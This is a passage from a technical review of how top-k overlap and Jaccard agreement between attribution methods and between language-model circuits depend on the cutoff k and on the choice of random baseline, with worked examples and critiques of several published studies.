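where the integral runs from θ = 0 to θ = arcsin ρ. The first term is the chance level, and the second is the overlap that the correlation adds. At q = 50 per cent, z is 0 and the integral is simply arcsin 0.8, or 0.927, which gives an overlap fraction of 0.80. Numerical integration gives the other rows:

| Selected fraction | o | J | Chance level of J | J divided by chance | Corrected overlap |
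|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | .95 | .91 | .82 | 1.1 | .51 |
| 50% | .80 | .66 | .33 | 2.0 | .59 |
| 10% | .56 | .39 | .053 | 7.4 | .51 |
| 1% | .38 | .23 | .005 | 46 | .37 |

Only the cutoff changes from row to row. Between the top half and the top 1 per cent, J falls from 0.66 to 0.23, while its ratio to the chance level rises from 2 to 46. Both results are correct, but a reader who saw only one would get the opposite impression from a reader who saw only the other.

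Users can look at the raw overlap to see how many of one method's highlighted items the other would also highlight, while the ratio is more useful to scientists who want to know how far the result is from chance. The corrected overlap varies less than either, but it still drops from 0.59 to 0.37. Selecting items by absolute value, as most attribution studies do, changes the figures but not the pattern. When 10 per cent of items are selected, for instance, the overlap fraction is about 0.50 instead of 0.56.

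van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, report the ratio, under the name "lift". They studied automatic scoring of sparse autoencoder features, in which one language model describes a feature and another scores the description. They checked whether the same features came out on top when they changed details of the procedure, and reported lift for k from 10 to 50. They chose lift because their experiments had different numbers of features, so raw values of J weren't comparable.

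However, the maximum possible lift falls as k grows. Two identical sets have a J of 1, so their lift is (2n − k) / k. With about 250 features, the number van der Ben and colleagues aimed for, perfect agreement gives a lift of 49 at k = 10 but only 9 at k = 50. Their highest lift at k = 10 was 43.87, for two of the scoring methods after they had reworded the descriptions. That is a J of roughly 0.9, which would give a lift of about 8 at k = 50. Lift also changes in large steps when k is small. At k = 10, a single shared feature raises it from 0 to 2.6.

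### Agreement in the extreme tail

In the normal example, overlap falls at small q because an item needs an exceptional score under both methods to be shared. With a correlation of 0.8, the second method's score for an item is

Y = 0.8X + 0.6E,

where X is the first method's score and E is independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. An item's expected score under the second method is therefore only 0.8 times its score under the first. Whether that is enough to pass the second method's cutoff depends on how high the cutoff is:

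- In the top 10 per cent, the cutoff is 1.28. The items selected by the first method have an average score of 1.76, so their average under the second method is 1.40, which is above the cutoff.
- In the top 1 per cent, the cutoff is 2.33. The items selected by the first method average 2.67, so their average under the second method is 2.13, which is below the cutoff. Most of them miss.

An item exactly at the first method's cutoff z has an expected score of 0.8z under the second method. To reach the same cutoff there, it needs noise to make up the remaining 0.2z, which is z/3 standard deviations of the noise. This shortfall grows as the cutoff rises. The overlap fraction falls to about 0.26 in the top 0.1 per cent and approaches zero as q does. It also approaches zero for normal scores with any other correlation below 1.

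The coefficient of tail dependence is the value that the overlap fraction approaches as q shrinks to zero. It is 0 for normal scores, so two methods can be strongly correlated overall and still share almost none of their very highest-scoring items.

With other score distributions, the proportion of selected items that two methods share can fall as k increases. Suppose two methods score 1,000 items, and both give ten of them a score of 20. The two methods' scores for the other 990 items are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The correlation is again about 0.8. At k = 10, both methods select exactly the ten items that scored 20. At k = 100, each method also selects 90 of the other 990 items. About eight of these coincide by chance, so the methods share about 18 of their 100 selected items.

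| Selected fraction | o, normal scores | o, ten shared large scores |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | .80 | .51 |
| 10% | .56 | .18 |
| 1% | .38 | 1 |

Moving from the top 10 per cent to the top 1 per cent therefore lowers overlap for the first pair of methods and raises it for the second, even though both pairs have the same correlation. For the second pair, agreement at the top 50 per cent is almost entirely due to chance.

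Top-k overlap depends only on the order of the items, so heavy-tailed scores, meaning scores with a few very large values, aren't enough to produce high overlap at the top, though people often attribute it to them. Exponentiating every score in the normal example gives both methods heavy tails but leaves every overlap unchanged. Overlap at the top is high only if the large scores belong to the same items under both methods. Neither a correlation coefficient nor a bar chart of one method's scores shows whether they do.

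### Choosing a random baseline

So far, "unrelated" has meant that every item has an equal chance of selection. This uniform baseline tests whether two methods share more items than random selections of the same size would. To use it, a researcher has to decide which items the methods could realistically have selected. Suppose an image has 1,000 pixels, 800 of them belong to a blank background that every method scores near zero, and each method selects 100. The chance level of J is 0.053 if all 1,000 pixels count as candidates, but 0.33 if only the 200 outside the background do. Two methods that have nothing in common except avoiding the background would therefore overlap far more than the first baseline predicts, but about as much as the second predicts.

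Processing the sets before comparing them also changes the chance level. *LLM Parameters for Math Across Languages* (2026) works this out for sets of model parameters that remain after subtracting one selection from another. If each original selection contains a fraction p of the parameters and all the selections are independent, a parameter survives the subtraction with probability p(1 − p). This product replaces q in the formula for J. For p = 0.1, the chance level drops from 0.053 to 0.047.

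Han and Kim show that a uniform baseline can set the chance level too low. They measured how well attribution scores recovered known binding patterns for models that predict where particular proteins bind to DNA. Researchers usually centre each stretch of DNA on a binding site, so the pattern tends to lie near the middle. For the protein CTCF, a uniform baseline gives a chance level of 0.0385, while a positional baseline, which accounts for where the patterns usually lie, gives 0.0697.

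The choice of chance level changed the conclusion for some published results, which Han and Kim read off a figure. For the proteins SP1 and TBP, recovery was 1.4 and 1.5 times the uniform chance level but only 0.7 and 0.8 times the positional one. These results compare a method with a known answer, but the same problem arises when comparing two methods. If both tend to select the middle of every input, their overlap will exceed the uniform chance level even if neither has detected anything about the model.

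Shuffling is another way to build a baseline. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) used two versions of it in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*. In the simpler one, they took two lists of 100 entries and marked 16 in each, because a cutoff of four selects 16 per cent of tokens on average. They then shuffled the marks and measured agreement, which averaged 0.54 over a thousand repetitions. For syntactic phrases, where the same cutoff selects 23 per cent, the average was 0.57.

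Those figures look high because the scale starts at 0.5. The measure gives a token 1 if both methods select it and 0.5 if only one does, then averages over every token selected at least once. For two methods this equals (1 + J) / 2. If each method selects 16 per cent of tokens, the J expected by chance is 0.087, which becomes 0.54 on this scale. An agreement of 0.6 corresponds to a J of only 0.2.

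In the second version, Kamp and colleagues checked a rule that adapts k to each sentence by shuffling each method's actual scores among the tokens and applying the rule again. This gives the same chance level as the uniform baseline when k is fixed, but the two can differ with a value threshold because shuffling preserves how many items each method selects. The shuffled baseline therefore tests whether the cutoff rule would produce the same overlap if the scores were attached to the wrong items. It also works for measures that use the sizes of the scores. *Fuzzy Jaccard Index* points out that the chance level of these measures depends on the distribution of the scores.

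Uniform and shuffled baselines both scatter the selected items, whereas real methods often highlight whole phrases or patches of an image. Two patches placed at random tend to overlap either heavily or not at all. Their average overlap may be close to that of scattered pixels, but the overlap varies much more from pair to pair. A p-value computed from scattered pixels will therefore overstate the significance of a chance overlap between patches.

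A score-weighted baseline is harder to beat than a uniform one. For each side, it draws items at random, but items with higher scores on that side are more likely to be drawn. Sheng and Fu used both baselines when they compared groups of connections in two versions of a model. The observed J was 0.163. The uniform baseline averaged 0.126, and 4 per cent of its draws matched or exceeded the observed value. The score-weighted baseline averaged 0.155, and 32 per cent of its draws matched or exceeded the observed value.

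By the usual 5 per cent standard, the overlap is significant against one baseline but not against the score-weighted one. The two versions may still be related. If both give high scores to the same connections, weighted draws from each will tend to pick those connections, so the baseline overlap will include some of the agreement the researcher wanted to detect. A score-weighted baseline tests whether the top sets share more than expected from the two lists of scores. To test whether the lists are related at all, the researcher needs a baseline that breaks the link between scores and items, as shuffling does.

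## What changing the cutoff does to agreement on text and tabular data

The scores of real attribution methods don't follow a normal distribution, so researchers have to test how agreement changes with the cutoff k. The result depends on the agreement measure as well as the methods. On the same data, one common measure can rise to 1 as k grows while another falls.

### Six measures from practitioners' answers

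Krishna and colleagues (preprint 2022, journal version 2024) asked 25 data scientists what they meant by disagreement. The interviewees cared about which features ranked highest, the order of those features, and whether each one pushed the prediction up or down. Some wanted to know whether two methods ranked particular features, such as salary and credit score, in the same order. 84 per cent of the interviewees had encountered disagreement in their daily work.

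The researchers built six measures from these answers. The table adds each measure's expected value for two unrelated rankings whose signs are equally likely to be positive or negative, first in general and then for the top five of seven features.

| Measure | What it calculates | Unrelated rankings | k = 5, n = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top-k sets, divided by k | k/n | .71 |
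| Rank agreement | Features at the same rank in both top-k sets, divided by k | 1/n | .14 |
| Sign agreement | Features in both top-k sets with the same sign, divided by k | k/2n | .36 |
| Signed rank agreement | Features with the same rank and sign in both top-k sets, divided by k | 1/2n | .07 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman's correlation over a chosen set of features | 0 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 1/2 | .50 |

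Feature agreement is the overlap fraction o, and its chance level grows with k. The chance level of rank agreement is 1/n for any k, because that is the probability that two unrelated rankings have the same feature at a given position.

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP) and four gradient methods. Their tabular data included COMPAS, which has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants and a label for their risk of reoffending, and German Credit, which has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants. For text they used AG News, a collection of news items that a model sorts by topic. They set k at 5 for their main COMPAS comparison and at 11 words for AG News. For German Credit they set it at a quarter, a half, three-quarters and all of the features. On photographs they used the top-k measures only for LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored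 regions of the picture, because they didn't think a set of single pixels meant much.

For a neural network on COMPAS, feature agreement and pairwise rank agreement tended to be slightly higher than the other four measures. The last column of the table shows that unrelated rankings would produce the same pattern. When each method selects five of seven features, any two methods must share at least three, so feature agreement can't drop below 0.6.

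A separate user study shows that feature agreement carries little information when k is close to n. The researchers showed 25 people pairs of COMPAS explanations as bar charts of all seven features, so feature agreement was 1 for every pair. For each pair of methods, they had also picked the defendant whose two explanations had the highest rank correlation. Even so, 68 per cent of the answers were "mostly disagree" or "completely disagree". People can evidently see disagreement that does not depend on a cutoff, because they also look at the order, signs and sizes of the bars.

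### Rising and falling with k

Kamp and colleagues (2023) say that Krishna's group and Neely's group both reported consistent disagreement without accounting for k. The criticism doesn't quite fit Neely and colleagues, who correlated whole rankings and had no k to choose. It is only partly fair to Krishna and colleagues, who used only k = 11 for text but plotted their tabular results at several values of k.

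On COMPAS, rank agreement and signed rank agreement fell as k increased. Rank agreement is the share of the top k positions where both methods have the same feature, so it falls when lower positions match less often than higher ones. Feature agreement, by contrast, must reach 1 when k equals n.

Suppose one method ranks seven features A, B, C, D, E, F, G and another ranks them A, B, D, C, F, G, E. At k = 2, feature agreement and rank agreement are both 1. At k = 7, feature agreement is still 1, but rank agreement is 0.29 because only A and B hold the same position in both lists. Whether agreement appears to hold or collapse at the larger k therefore depends on which measure a researcher plots.

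Changing k had less effect on which methods agreed with each other. At every k, on every measure and model, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Gradient × input, which multiplies each gradient by the input value, agreed strongly with integrated gradients. Methods from different pairs disagreed strongly.

Comparisons between datasets are less reliable. Rank agreement was lower on German Credit than on COMPAS, and Krishna and colleagues suggest this is because German Credit's 20 features can be ordered in more ways than COMPAS's seven. Some of the gap would therefore appear even with unrelated methods, whose rank agreement would average 0.05 on German Credit and 0.14 on COMPAS. The raw figures don't show how much of the gap remains after accounting for chance.

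The AG News figures also need care, because rank agreement counts a shared word only when both methods put it in the same position. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, which the researchers read as disagreement on more than 90 per cent of the top words. But if a second method puts one new word first and then copies the first method's order, the two share 10 of their top 11 words and their rank agreement is zero. Feature agreement, which ignores order, is less strict and reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient × input.

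Feature agreement at the fixed k of 11 also depends on text length. Unrelated methods would have a feature agreement of 0.25 in a text of average length (about 44 words), 0.5 in a 22-word text, and 0.125 in an 88-word text.

### Fixed k on sentence pairs

Kamp and colleagues studied the choice of k directly in a 2023 experiment. They used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A pair has 21 tokens on average, and human annotators highlighted about four of them as the reason for the label. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, ten times and kept the copy whose attribution scores differed least from the rest. They then ran six methods on it: LIME, Partition SHAP (a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring tokens), the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and each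 of these two gradient methods multiplied by the input.

They measured overlap with agreement@k, the measure behind the 0.54 and 0.57 baselines described earlier. For m methods, each token w gets a relevance

r(w) = (number of methods that select w) / m,

and the agreement for a sentence is

agreement@k = (sum of r(w) over all tokens) / (number of tokens that at least one method selects).

The formula excludes tokens that no method selects, so the agreement score does not rise when methods ignore the same word. If every method selects exactly k tokens, the relevances add up to k, and the formula simplifies to k divided by the number of different tokens selected.

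The lowest possible value is 0.5 when comparing two methods and 1/6 when comparing six. The published results are averages over pairs, so a difference of 0.1 on this scale is a difference of 0.2 in J.

At fixed k, the pairs of methods fell into three groups. Partition SHAP and LIME agreed far more than any other pair, especially at small k. Every pair that included integrated gradients or gradient × input was in the lowest group, and the rest were in between. As k grew, agreement rose in the low and middle groups. Some of that rise is due to chance, because in a 21-token input, unrelated methods would average about 0.52 at k = 1, 0.55 at k = 4 and 0.66 at k = 10.

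Agreement at small k can also be low because methods favour different words within the same phrase. In their 2024 follow-up on the same task, Kamp and colleagues looked at 1,963 two-word determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships". With k = 4, the plain gradient selected the noun in 99 per cent of them. In about half of those cases, gradient × input selected the determiner. Both methods had picked out the same phrase, but this was often counted as a miss when overlap was measured by token.

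The strong agreement between SHAP and LIME contradicts Krishna and colleagues, who found that gradient methods agreed best with one another on text. The two experiments used different models, datasets, versions of SHAP and values of k, so the difference in k may or may not explain the conflicting results.

Atanasova and colleagues reported in 2020 that gradient methods matched human highlights better than other methods did, but Attanasio and colleagues reported the reverse in 2022. The choice of k could produce such a conflict, because Partition SHAP and LIME came close to the human highlights at small k, while gradient methods generally needed a larger k. Kamp and colleagues partly agree with both earlier studies, since the plain gradient did well and most other gradient methods did not.

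### Dynamic k

If methods need different values of k, one option is to let each method set its own for every sentence. Kamp and colleagues borrowed a technique for detecting events in time series, and call the result dynamic k:

1. Put the scores in sentence order, not in order of size.
2. Mark each token that scores higher than both its left and its right neighbour.
3. Keep the marked tokens that score above the sentence's mean. Their number is k.

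The name is a little misleading, because the selected tokens aren't always the k highest-scoring ones. Suppose methods R and S score eight tokens as follows:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method R | .05 | .30 | .28 | .04 | .10 | .15 | .02 | .06 |
| Method S | .05 | .29 | .31 | .04 | .10 | .14 | .02 | .05 |

The mean score is .125 for both methods. Method R has peaks at tokens 2 and 6, so its dynamic k is 2. Token 3 has the second-highest score but isn't a peak because token 2, next to it, scores higher, and the rule treats the two tokens as one signal. This spreads the highlights across the sentence, as the researchers intended.

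The rule can also reduce agreement. Method S has its peaks at tokens 3 and 6, so the two selections share one of the three tokens they cover, and J is 0.33. With a fixed k of 2, both methods select tokens 2 and 3, and J is 1. A near-tie between neighbouring tokens causes the disagreement here, just as a near-tie at the cutoff does with a fixed k.

On e-SNLI, the rule selected 4.5 tokens on average for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for integrated gradients. It mainly helped the two methods that had agreed least with the others. The changes in their agreement, compared with each fixed k, were:

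| Fixed k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | +.10 | +.08 | +.05 | +.02 | +.01 |
| Integrated gradients | +.01 | +.04 | +.02 | +.01 | .00 |

There was no improvement for either above k = 5. The researchers describe these scores as summed over pairs of methods, so the +.10 may not be the gain for a typical pair. Under dynamic k, SHAP, LIME and the plain gradient also lost their advantage over the other methods.

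### More agreement, or just more tokens?

Dynamic k improved agreement for two methods, but only compared with a fixed k of five or less. It selected about seven tokens for each of these methods, and a fixed top-6 or top-7 set did at least as well. Since overlap tends to grow with the number of tokens selected, dynamic k may have raised agreement just by selecting more tokens.

In their 2024 follow-up, Kamp and colleagues accept that selecting more tokens makes agreement easier, and they test their own rule, dynamic k. Their first comparison is too generous to dynamic k because they calculated the random baseline for a fixed k of 4. Average agreement under dynamic k was 0.61, against a baseline of 0.54. But across the six methods, dynamic k selected an average of 5.7 tokens from sentences averaging 24.4 tokens. Random selections of that size would have an average agreement of about 0.57,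 which reduces the margin from 0.07 to 0.04.

The same thing happened when they compared phrases. They used a parser to divide each sentence into phrases, about 15 on average, and counted a phrase as selected if a method had picked any token in it. Switching from k = 4 to dynamic k raised phrase-level agreement by up to 0.07, with the largest gain for integrated gradients and gradient × input. But the number of phrases these methods selected nearly doubled, from 3.7 and 3.6 to 6.9 and 6.5. If the selections were unrelated, that increase alone would raise the expected agreement from 0.57 to 0.64, as large as the reported gain.

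The second test, which uses the shuffled baseline described earlier, is much better. A method's real selection should agree more with other methods' selections than with the selection dynamic k makes from that method's shuffled scores.

| Method | Average tokens selected | Agreement with own shuffled scores | Agreement with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition SHAP | 4.5 | .56 | .56 to .78 |
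| Plain gradient | 4.6 | .56 | .58 to .68 |
| LIME | 5.3 | .57 | .57 to .78 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 5.7 | .58 | .58 to .64 |
| Gradient × input | 6.8 | .59 | .56 to .60 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.3 | .60 | .58 to .59 |

Integrated gradients agreed less with every other method than with its own shuffled scores, and gradient × input's agreement with at least one method fell below its baseline. The objection was largely correct for these two methods, which were the ones dynamic k had appeared to help.

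"Below chance" probably overstates how badly integrated gradients does. The chance baseline compares a method with its shuffled copy, which selects about the same number of tokens, but integrated gradients selects many more tokens than most of the methods it is compared with. Two unrelated selections of 7.3 tokens each from 24.4 would score about 0.59 on average, while unrelated selections of 7.3 and 4.5 tokens would score about 0.56. Against a baseline that accounted for this difference in size, integrated gradients would score roughly at chance.

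Negative scores help explain why the rule selected so many tokens. Some methods give many tokens a negative score, which lowers the sentence's mean, so small and even negative peaks can exceed it. The researchers tried twelve thresholds and chose the mean of only the positive scores. With that threshold, each of the six methods selected between 3.3 and 4.6 tokens on average, close to the human average of 4. The average fell from 7.3 to 3.5 for integrated gradients and stayed at 4.6 for the plain gradient.

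With the revised threshold, all six methods beat their shuffled baselines for both tokens and phrases. This is a real improvement, but the researchers chose the threshold partly because it passed this test, and a second dataset would make the result more convincing.

Changing the cutoff also weakens one of Kamp and colleagues' own conclusions. They call integrated gradients and gradient × input unreliable, and speculate that they are less faithful, partly because both failed the shuffled test. But both methods passed with a different cutoff and the same model and scores, so the cutoff was at least partly responsible for the failure.

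### Whether comparisons survive a change of k

In many studies, the level of agreement is less important than which conditions have more of it. If the conditions rank the same at every k, the choice of k matters less.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* reports one of the more thorough checks of this kind, though it compares models instead of attribution methods. The Rashomon effect occurs when many models perform about equally well but may rely on different evidence. For each dataset and training set-up, the researchers trained 100 neural networks that differed only in their initial weights, only in the order of the training data, only in which units were randomly switched off during training, or in all three. They then paired networks that had similar accuracy and predicted the same class for an input. They applied the same attribution method to both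 networks and calculated the overlap fraction at the top 5, 10, 20 and 25 per cent of features.

Changing the cutoff changed how much the explanations overlapped, but the ranking of conditions by overlap was broadly stable. Networks that differed in data order or in the units switched off generally had more similar explanations than networks with different initial weights. Conditions swapped ranks mainly when their overlaps were close. The pattern held for four attribution methods and was clearer on tabular data than on images.

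This result may not apply to comparisons between different methods. Here both sides of each comparison used the same scoring formula, so their scores probably had similar distributions, and changing k affected both similarly. LIME and integrated gradients can distribute their scores very differently, and on e-SNLI, agreement rose at different rates for different pairs of methods.

The average overlap between unrelated selections depends only on the fraction of features selected, so with a top 10 per cent cutoff it is about 0.1 for both the image dataset CIFAR-10 and a table with few features. The paper suggests that incidental agreement is likelier on CIFAR-10, where the top 10 per cent contains about 307 input values, but this is true only of the chance of sharing at least one feature. Two unrelated selections of 307 will almost certainly share something, while two unrelated selections of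 2 from the 21 features of the Waveform dataset share nothing 81 per cent of the time. Chance overlap also varies more on Waveform, where it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. Its standard deviation is 0.20, compared with 0.016 for CIFAR-10.

Other recent work still relies on one value of k. Díaz Esteban-Herreros, Muñoz-Valero and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification*, compared five attribution methods on a language model that sorts medical abstracts into five categories. They kept the top 20 tokens from each method and calculated J for every pair of methods. They chose J partly because it is "threshold-free once the Top-k sets are defined".

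The measured agreement depends on the threshold k, because k determines what the two sets contain. Once the sets are fixed, J needs no further settings. Díaz Esteban-Herreros and colleagues acknowledge that k is a design parameter. They tried other values before settling on 20, and say that J varied more across pairs at k = 5 and k = 10, while k = 50 and k = 100 brought in filler words without changing the comparative pattern much. They give no figures for these other values, so a reader can't check how stable the pattern was.

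Their main finding is that methods agree more where the model performs better. Average J was 0.335 for cancers, where the model correctly identified 86 per cent of abstracts, and 0.171 for general conditions, where it identified 6 per cent. Each average comes from ten pairs of methods on a single abstract, so the gap could partly reflect the lengths of the two abstracts. With k = 20, unrelated methods would have an average J of about 0.11 on a 100-token abstract and 0.03 on a 300-token one. That difference of 0.08 is about half the gap between the two categories.

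The sets in this study can't all have contained 20 items either. Two sets of 20 that share s tokens have a J of s / (40 − s), which gives 0.026 for one shared token and 0.053 for two. LIME and occlusion, a method that masks one token at a time, have a reported J of 0.036 on the general abstract, which falls between those two values. It equals 1/28, so the two sets had 29 entries between them instead of 40. SHAP and LIME have a J of 0.529 on the heart-disease abstract, which equals 9/17 and implies 26 entries. The researchers may have merged word pieces or repeated words before counting, since a set holds each word only once. Whatever the reason, the number of items compared varied from pair to pair, which changed the chance level of J and possibly the highest J a pair could reach.

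## Overlap between circuits and between sets of neurons

A sentence may have twenty tokens, whereas GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, of which a circuit may contain only a few dozen. Two small circuits chosen at random would share almost no connections, so a Jaccard index of 0.1 can be strong evidence that two circuits are related, even though it would mean little for two sets of tokens from a sentence. Comparing circuits is harder in other ways, because circuits often differ in size, many of their components have tied scores, and the measured overlap depends on whether a researcher counts shared attention heads, connections or single weights.

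### How connection scores become a circuit

Researchers usually start with pairs of prompts. If the normal prompt is "The book on the table", the altered one might be "The books on the table", which calls for a different verb. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, define the importance of a connection e for one such pair as

S(e) = Y(x, Mₑ(x′)) − Y(x, Mₑ(x)),

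where x is the normal prompt, x′ is the altered one, Mₑ is the signal that passes through the connection, and Y is a measure of the model's output, such as its preference for singular verbs over plural ones. To calculate S(e), a researcher replaces one signal with its value from the altered prompt, leaves everything else alone, and records how much the output changes. An exact calculation takes two runs of the model per connection, or about 65,000 runs for each pair of prompts in GPT-2 small. Most researchers therefore estimate the scores with edge attribution patching (EAP), or with EAP-IG, which averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts.

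They then combine each connection's scores across all the prompts, usually by averaging, and apply a cutoff. Some procedures then remove more connections. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) selects a target number of connections and then removes any that lead nowhere or receive nothing, so the final circuit may be slightly smaller than the target.

If the cutoff is a limit on performance loss, it determines the circuit's size and can also change how models rank by size. Sheng and Fu tried five limits between 0.04 and 0.20 for their models of formal proof. The average circuit shrank from about 62,000 components at the strictest limit to about 41,000 at the loosest. At 0.04, models previously trained on the full curriculum had the largest circuits, but from 0.08 upwards, models previously trained only on single-rule proofs did. Only 30 per cent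 of the searches met the 0.04 limit. The rest used the candidate with the lowest loss, and this fallback may partly explain the reversal.

### How much a circuit changes with the data

Méloux and colleagues tested how far a circuit depends on the prompts behind it. They used three standard tasks:

- In indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to work out who receives something. After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the answer is "Mary".
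- In subject-verb agreement (SVA), it has to choose a singular or plural verb.
- In Greater-Than, it has to complete a year so that it is later than one in the prompt.

For each task they made 100 new datasets by bootstrapping, which means drawing prompts from the original dataset with replacement. They ran EAP-IG on each new dataset and calculated J for every pair of circuits. The average across models and tasks was 0.561, but the individual results varied widely:

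| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | not reported | .42 | .33 |
| IOI | .67 | .39 | .34 |
| SVA | 1.00 | .66 | .69 |

The perfect score needs some caution because Méloux and colleagues report two figures for the same circuits that are hard to reconcile. They report a difference of zero between the circuits' output probabilities and the full model's, but also different answers on 8 per cent of prompts.

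Noisy scores explain much of the instability. When the researchers calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's score across prompts was typically about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean, and connections whose scores differ by less than that can easily swap places at the cutoff.

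Circuits were more alike when the researchers used freshly generated datasets (an average J of 0.790) or paraphrased prompts (0.799) than when they used bootstrapping. The paraphrasing average leaves out SVA, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. On the five model-task combinations that all three tests cover, the averages are 0.43 for bootstrapping, 0.75 for fresh datasets and 0.80 for paraphrasing.

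Méloux and colleagues conclude that circuits are more sensitive to sampling noise than to changes in the prompts' wording. However, bootstrapping is supposed to imitate the variation between fresh samples of the same size, so bootstrapped and fresh samples should give similar results. The circuits also performed very differently. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on IOI, the bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full model on 69 per cent of prompts, compared with 22 per cent for circuits from fresh datasets. The two tests probably differed in something besides sampling noise, perhaps the number of prompts or the size of the circuits.

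### Counting the shared connections

Méloux and colleagues also kept the data fixed and changed the method. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they compared seven configurations and reported each circuit's size and its J with a "median" circuit, a central one among the seven. Those figures are enough to recover the number of shared connections. Rearranging J = m / (a + b − m) gives

m = J(a + b) / (1 + J),

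where a and b are the sizes of the two circuits and m is the number of connections they share. For Greater-Than, the median circuit has 28 connections, and every result comes out within rounding of a whole number:

| Method, how it combines scores, replacement signal | Connections | J | Size ceiling | Shared with the median circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean | 28 | 1 | 1 | 28 |
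| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, altered prompt | 16 | .571 | .571 | 16 |
| Clean-corrupted, sum, altered prompt | 16 | .419 | .571 | 13 |
| EAP, sum, altered prompt | 23 | .417 | .821 | 15 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, mean by position | 33 | .298 | .848 | 14 |
| EAP-IG (activations), sum, altered prompt | 17 | .098 | .607 | 4 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), median, altered prompt | 10 | .086 | .357 | 3 |

Some versions of EAP-IG move step by step between the two prompts' inputs, while others move between their internal activations. The clean-corrupted method uses only the gradients at the two endpoints.

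The second circuit in the table lies entirely inside the median circuit, but its J is only 0.571 because it has 16 connections and the median circuit has 28. The clean-corrupted and EAP circuits have almost the same J, but the clean-corrupted circuit shares 13 of its 16 connections with the median circuit and the EAP circuit shares 15 of its 23. The circuit in the last row has the lowest J, but it shares 30 per cent of its connections with the median circuit, compared with 24 per cent for the circuit in the row above.

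Méloux and colleagues describe the J of 0.086 as "almost a disjoint subgraph". The circuits have 10 and 28 connections, so J could not exceed 0.36, and they share three connections, which is low but far from zero. Even in GPT-2 small, unrelated circuits of these sizes would share three or more connections less than once in ten million draws, and such overlap would be rarer still in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which is larger.

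Most of the disagreement between the median circuit and the configuration with a J of 0.086 comes from taking the median of the scores instead of the sum. That configuration also replaces signals with values from the altered prompt instead of an average. Changing only the replacement signal gives the circuit of 16 connections, all of which are in the median circuit. Changing both gives the circuit of 10, which shares three connections with the median circuit and therefore at most three with the circuit of 16.

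On IOI, J varies mostly because the circuits differ in size. The median circuit has six connections. EAP selected three, the two versions of EAP-IG that use the sum with ordinary replacement signals each selected seven, and EAP-IG (activations) selected twelve. Each of these four circuits shares exactly two connections with the median circuit, but J is 0.286 for the circuit with three connections, 0.182 for the two with seven, and 0.125 for the one with twelve.

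The IOI comparison is also between circuits that mostly don't reproduce the full model's behaviour. Their answers differed from the model's on 69 to 82 per cent of prompts. The Greater-Than circuits did much better, with an error of about 20 per cent for six of the seven.

In a separate experiment on GPT-2 small, circuits differed from one another, but only within a small part of the network. Méloux and colleagues examined 330 circuits for Greater-Than, made with many combinations of settings, and found that only 464 of the 32,491 connections (1.4 per cent) appeared in any of them. Of these, 94 appeared in at least 30 per cent of the circuits and seven in more than 80 per cent.

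The baseline also matters here. Two unrelated circuits of 100 connections each would have an average J of 0.0015 if their connections could come from anywhere in the network, but 0.12 if they could come only from those 464 connections.

### Overlap at different circuit sizes

Plotting J against circuit size is one way to avoid relying on a single cutoff. Wu and colleagues did this for EAP-IG and their own method, conductance-based EAP (CEAP). For each task, they drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000, found a circuit of the same target size from each set, and averaged J over the six pairs of circuits. They repeated this at a range of sizes.

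CEAP differs from EAP-IG in how it weights the steps between the altered prompt and the normal one. Suppose a signal rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first of two steps, where the gradient is 2, and from 0.9 to 1 in the second, where the gradient is 0. EAP-IG gives each step half of the total change, so the score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. CEAP uses the actual change in each step, so the score is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. EAP-IG undervalues this connection because most of the change took place where the gradient was high.

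Across four models and three tasks, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as EAP-IG's did. Wu and colleagues compared the methods at matching circuit sizes, so differences in size don't explain CEAP's advantage. Readers can also check that the advantage doesn't depend on one convenient cutoff. CEAP's circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about as well as EAP-IG's did, so the greater overlap didn't come from choosing irrelevant connections.

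Overlap can fall as circuits grow. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran EAP on IOI prompts that differed only in the people's names, which shouldn't affect how the model does the task. The average J between the resulting circuits fell as the circuits included more connections. Chance overlap rises with circuit size, so the fall must come from the scores. Most likely, the highest-scoring connections are the same whatever the names, while lower-ranked connections have scores so close together that small changes reorder them.

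Wu and colleagues calculated J separately for each sentence template. When they found a circuit for each of 1,000 SVA prompts in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two groups that matched groups of templates. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. An average J over prompts from both groups would therefore describe neither group, and it would change with the mix of templates.

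### Ties between attention heads

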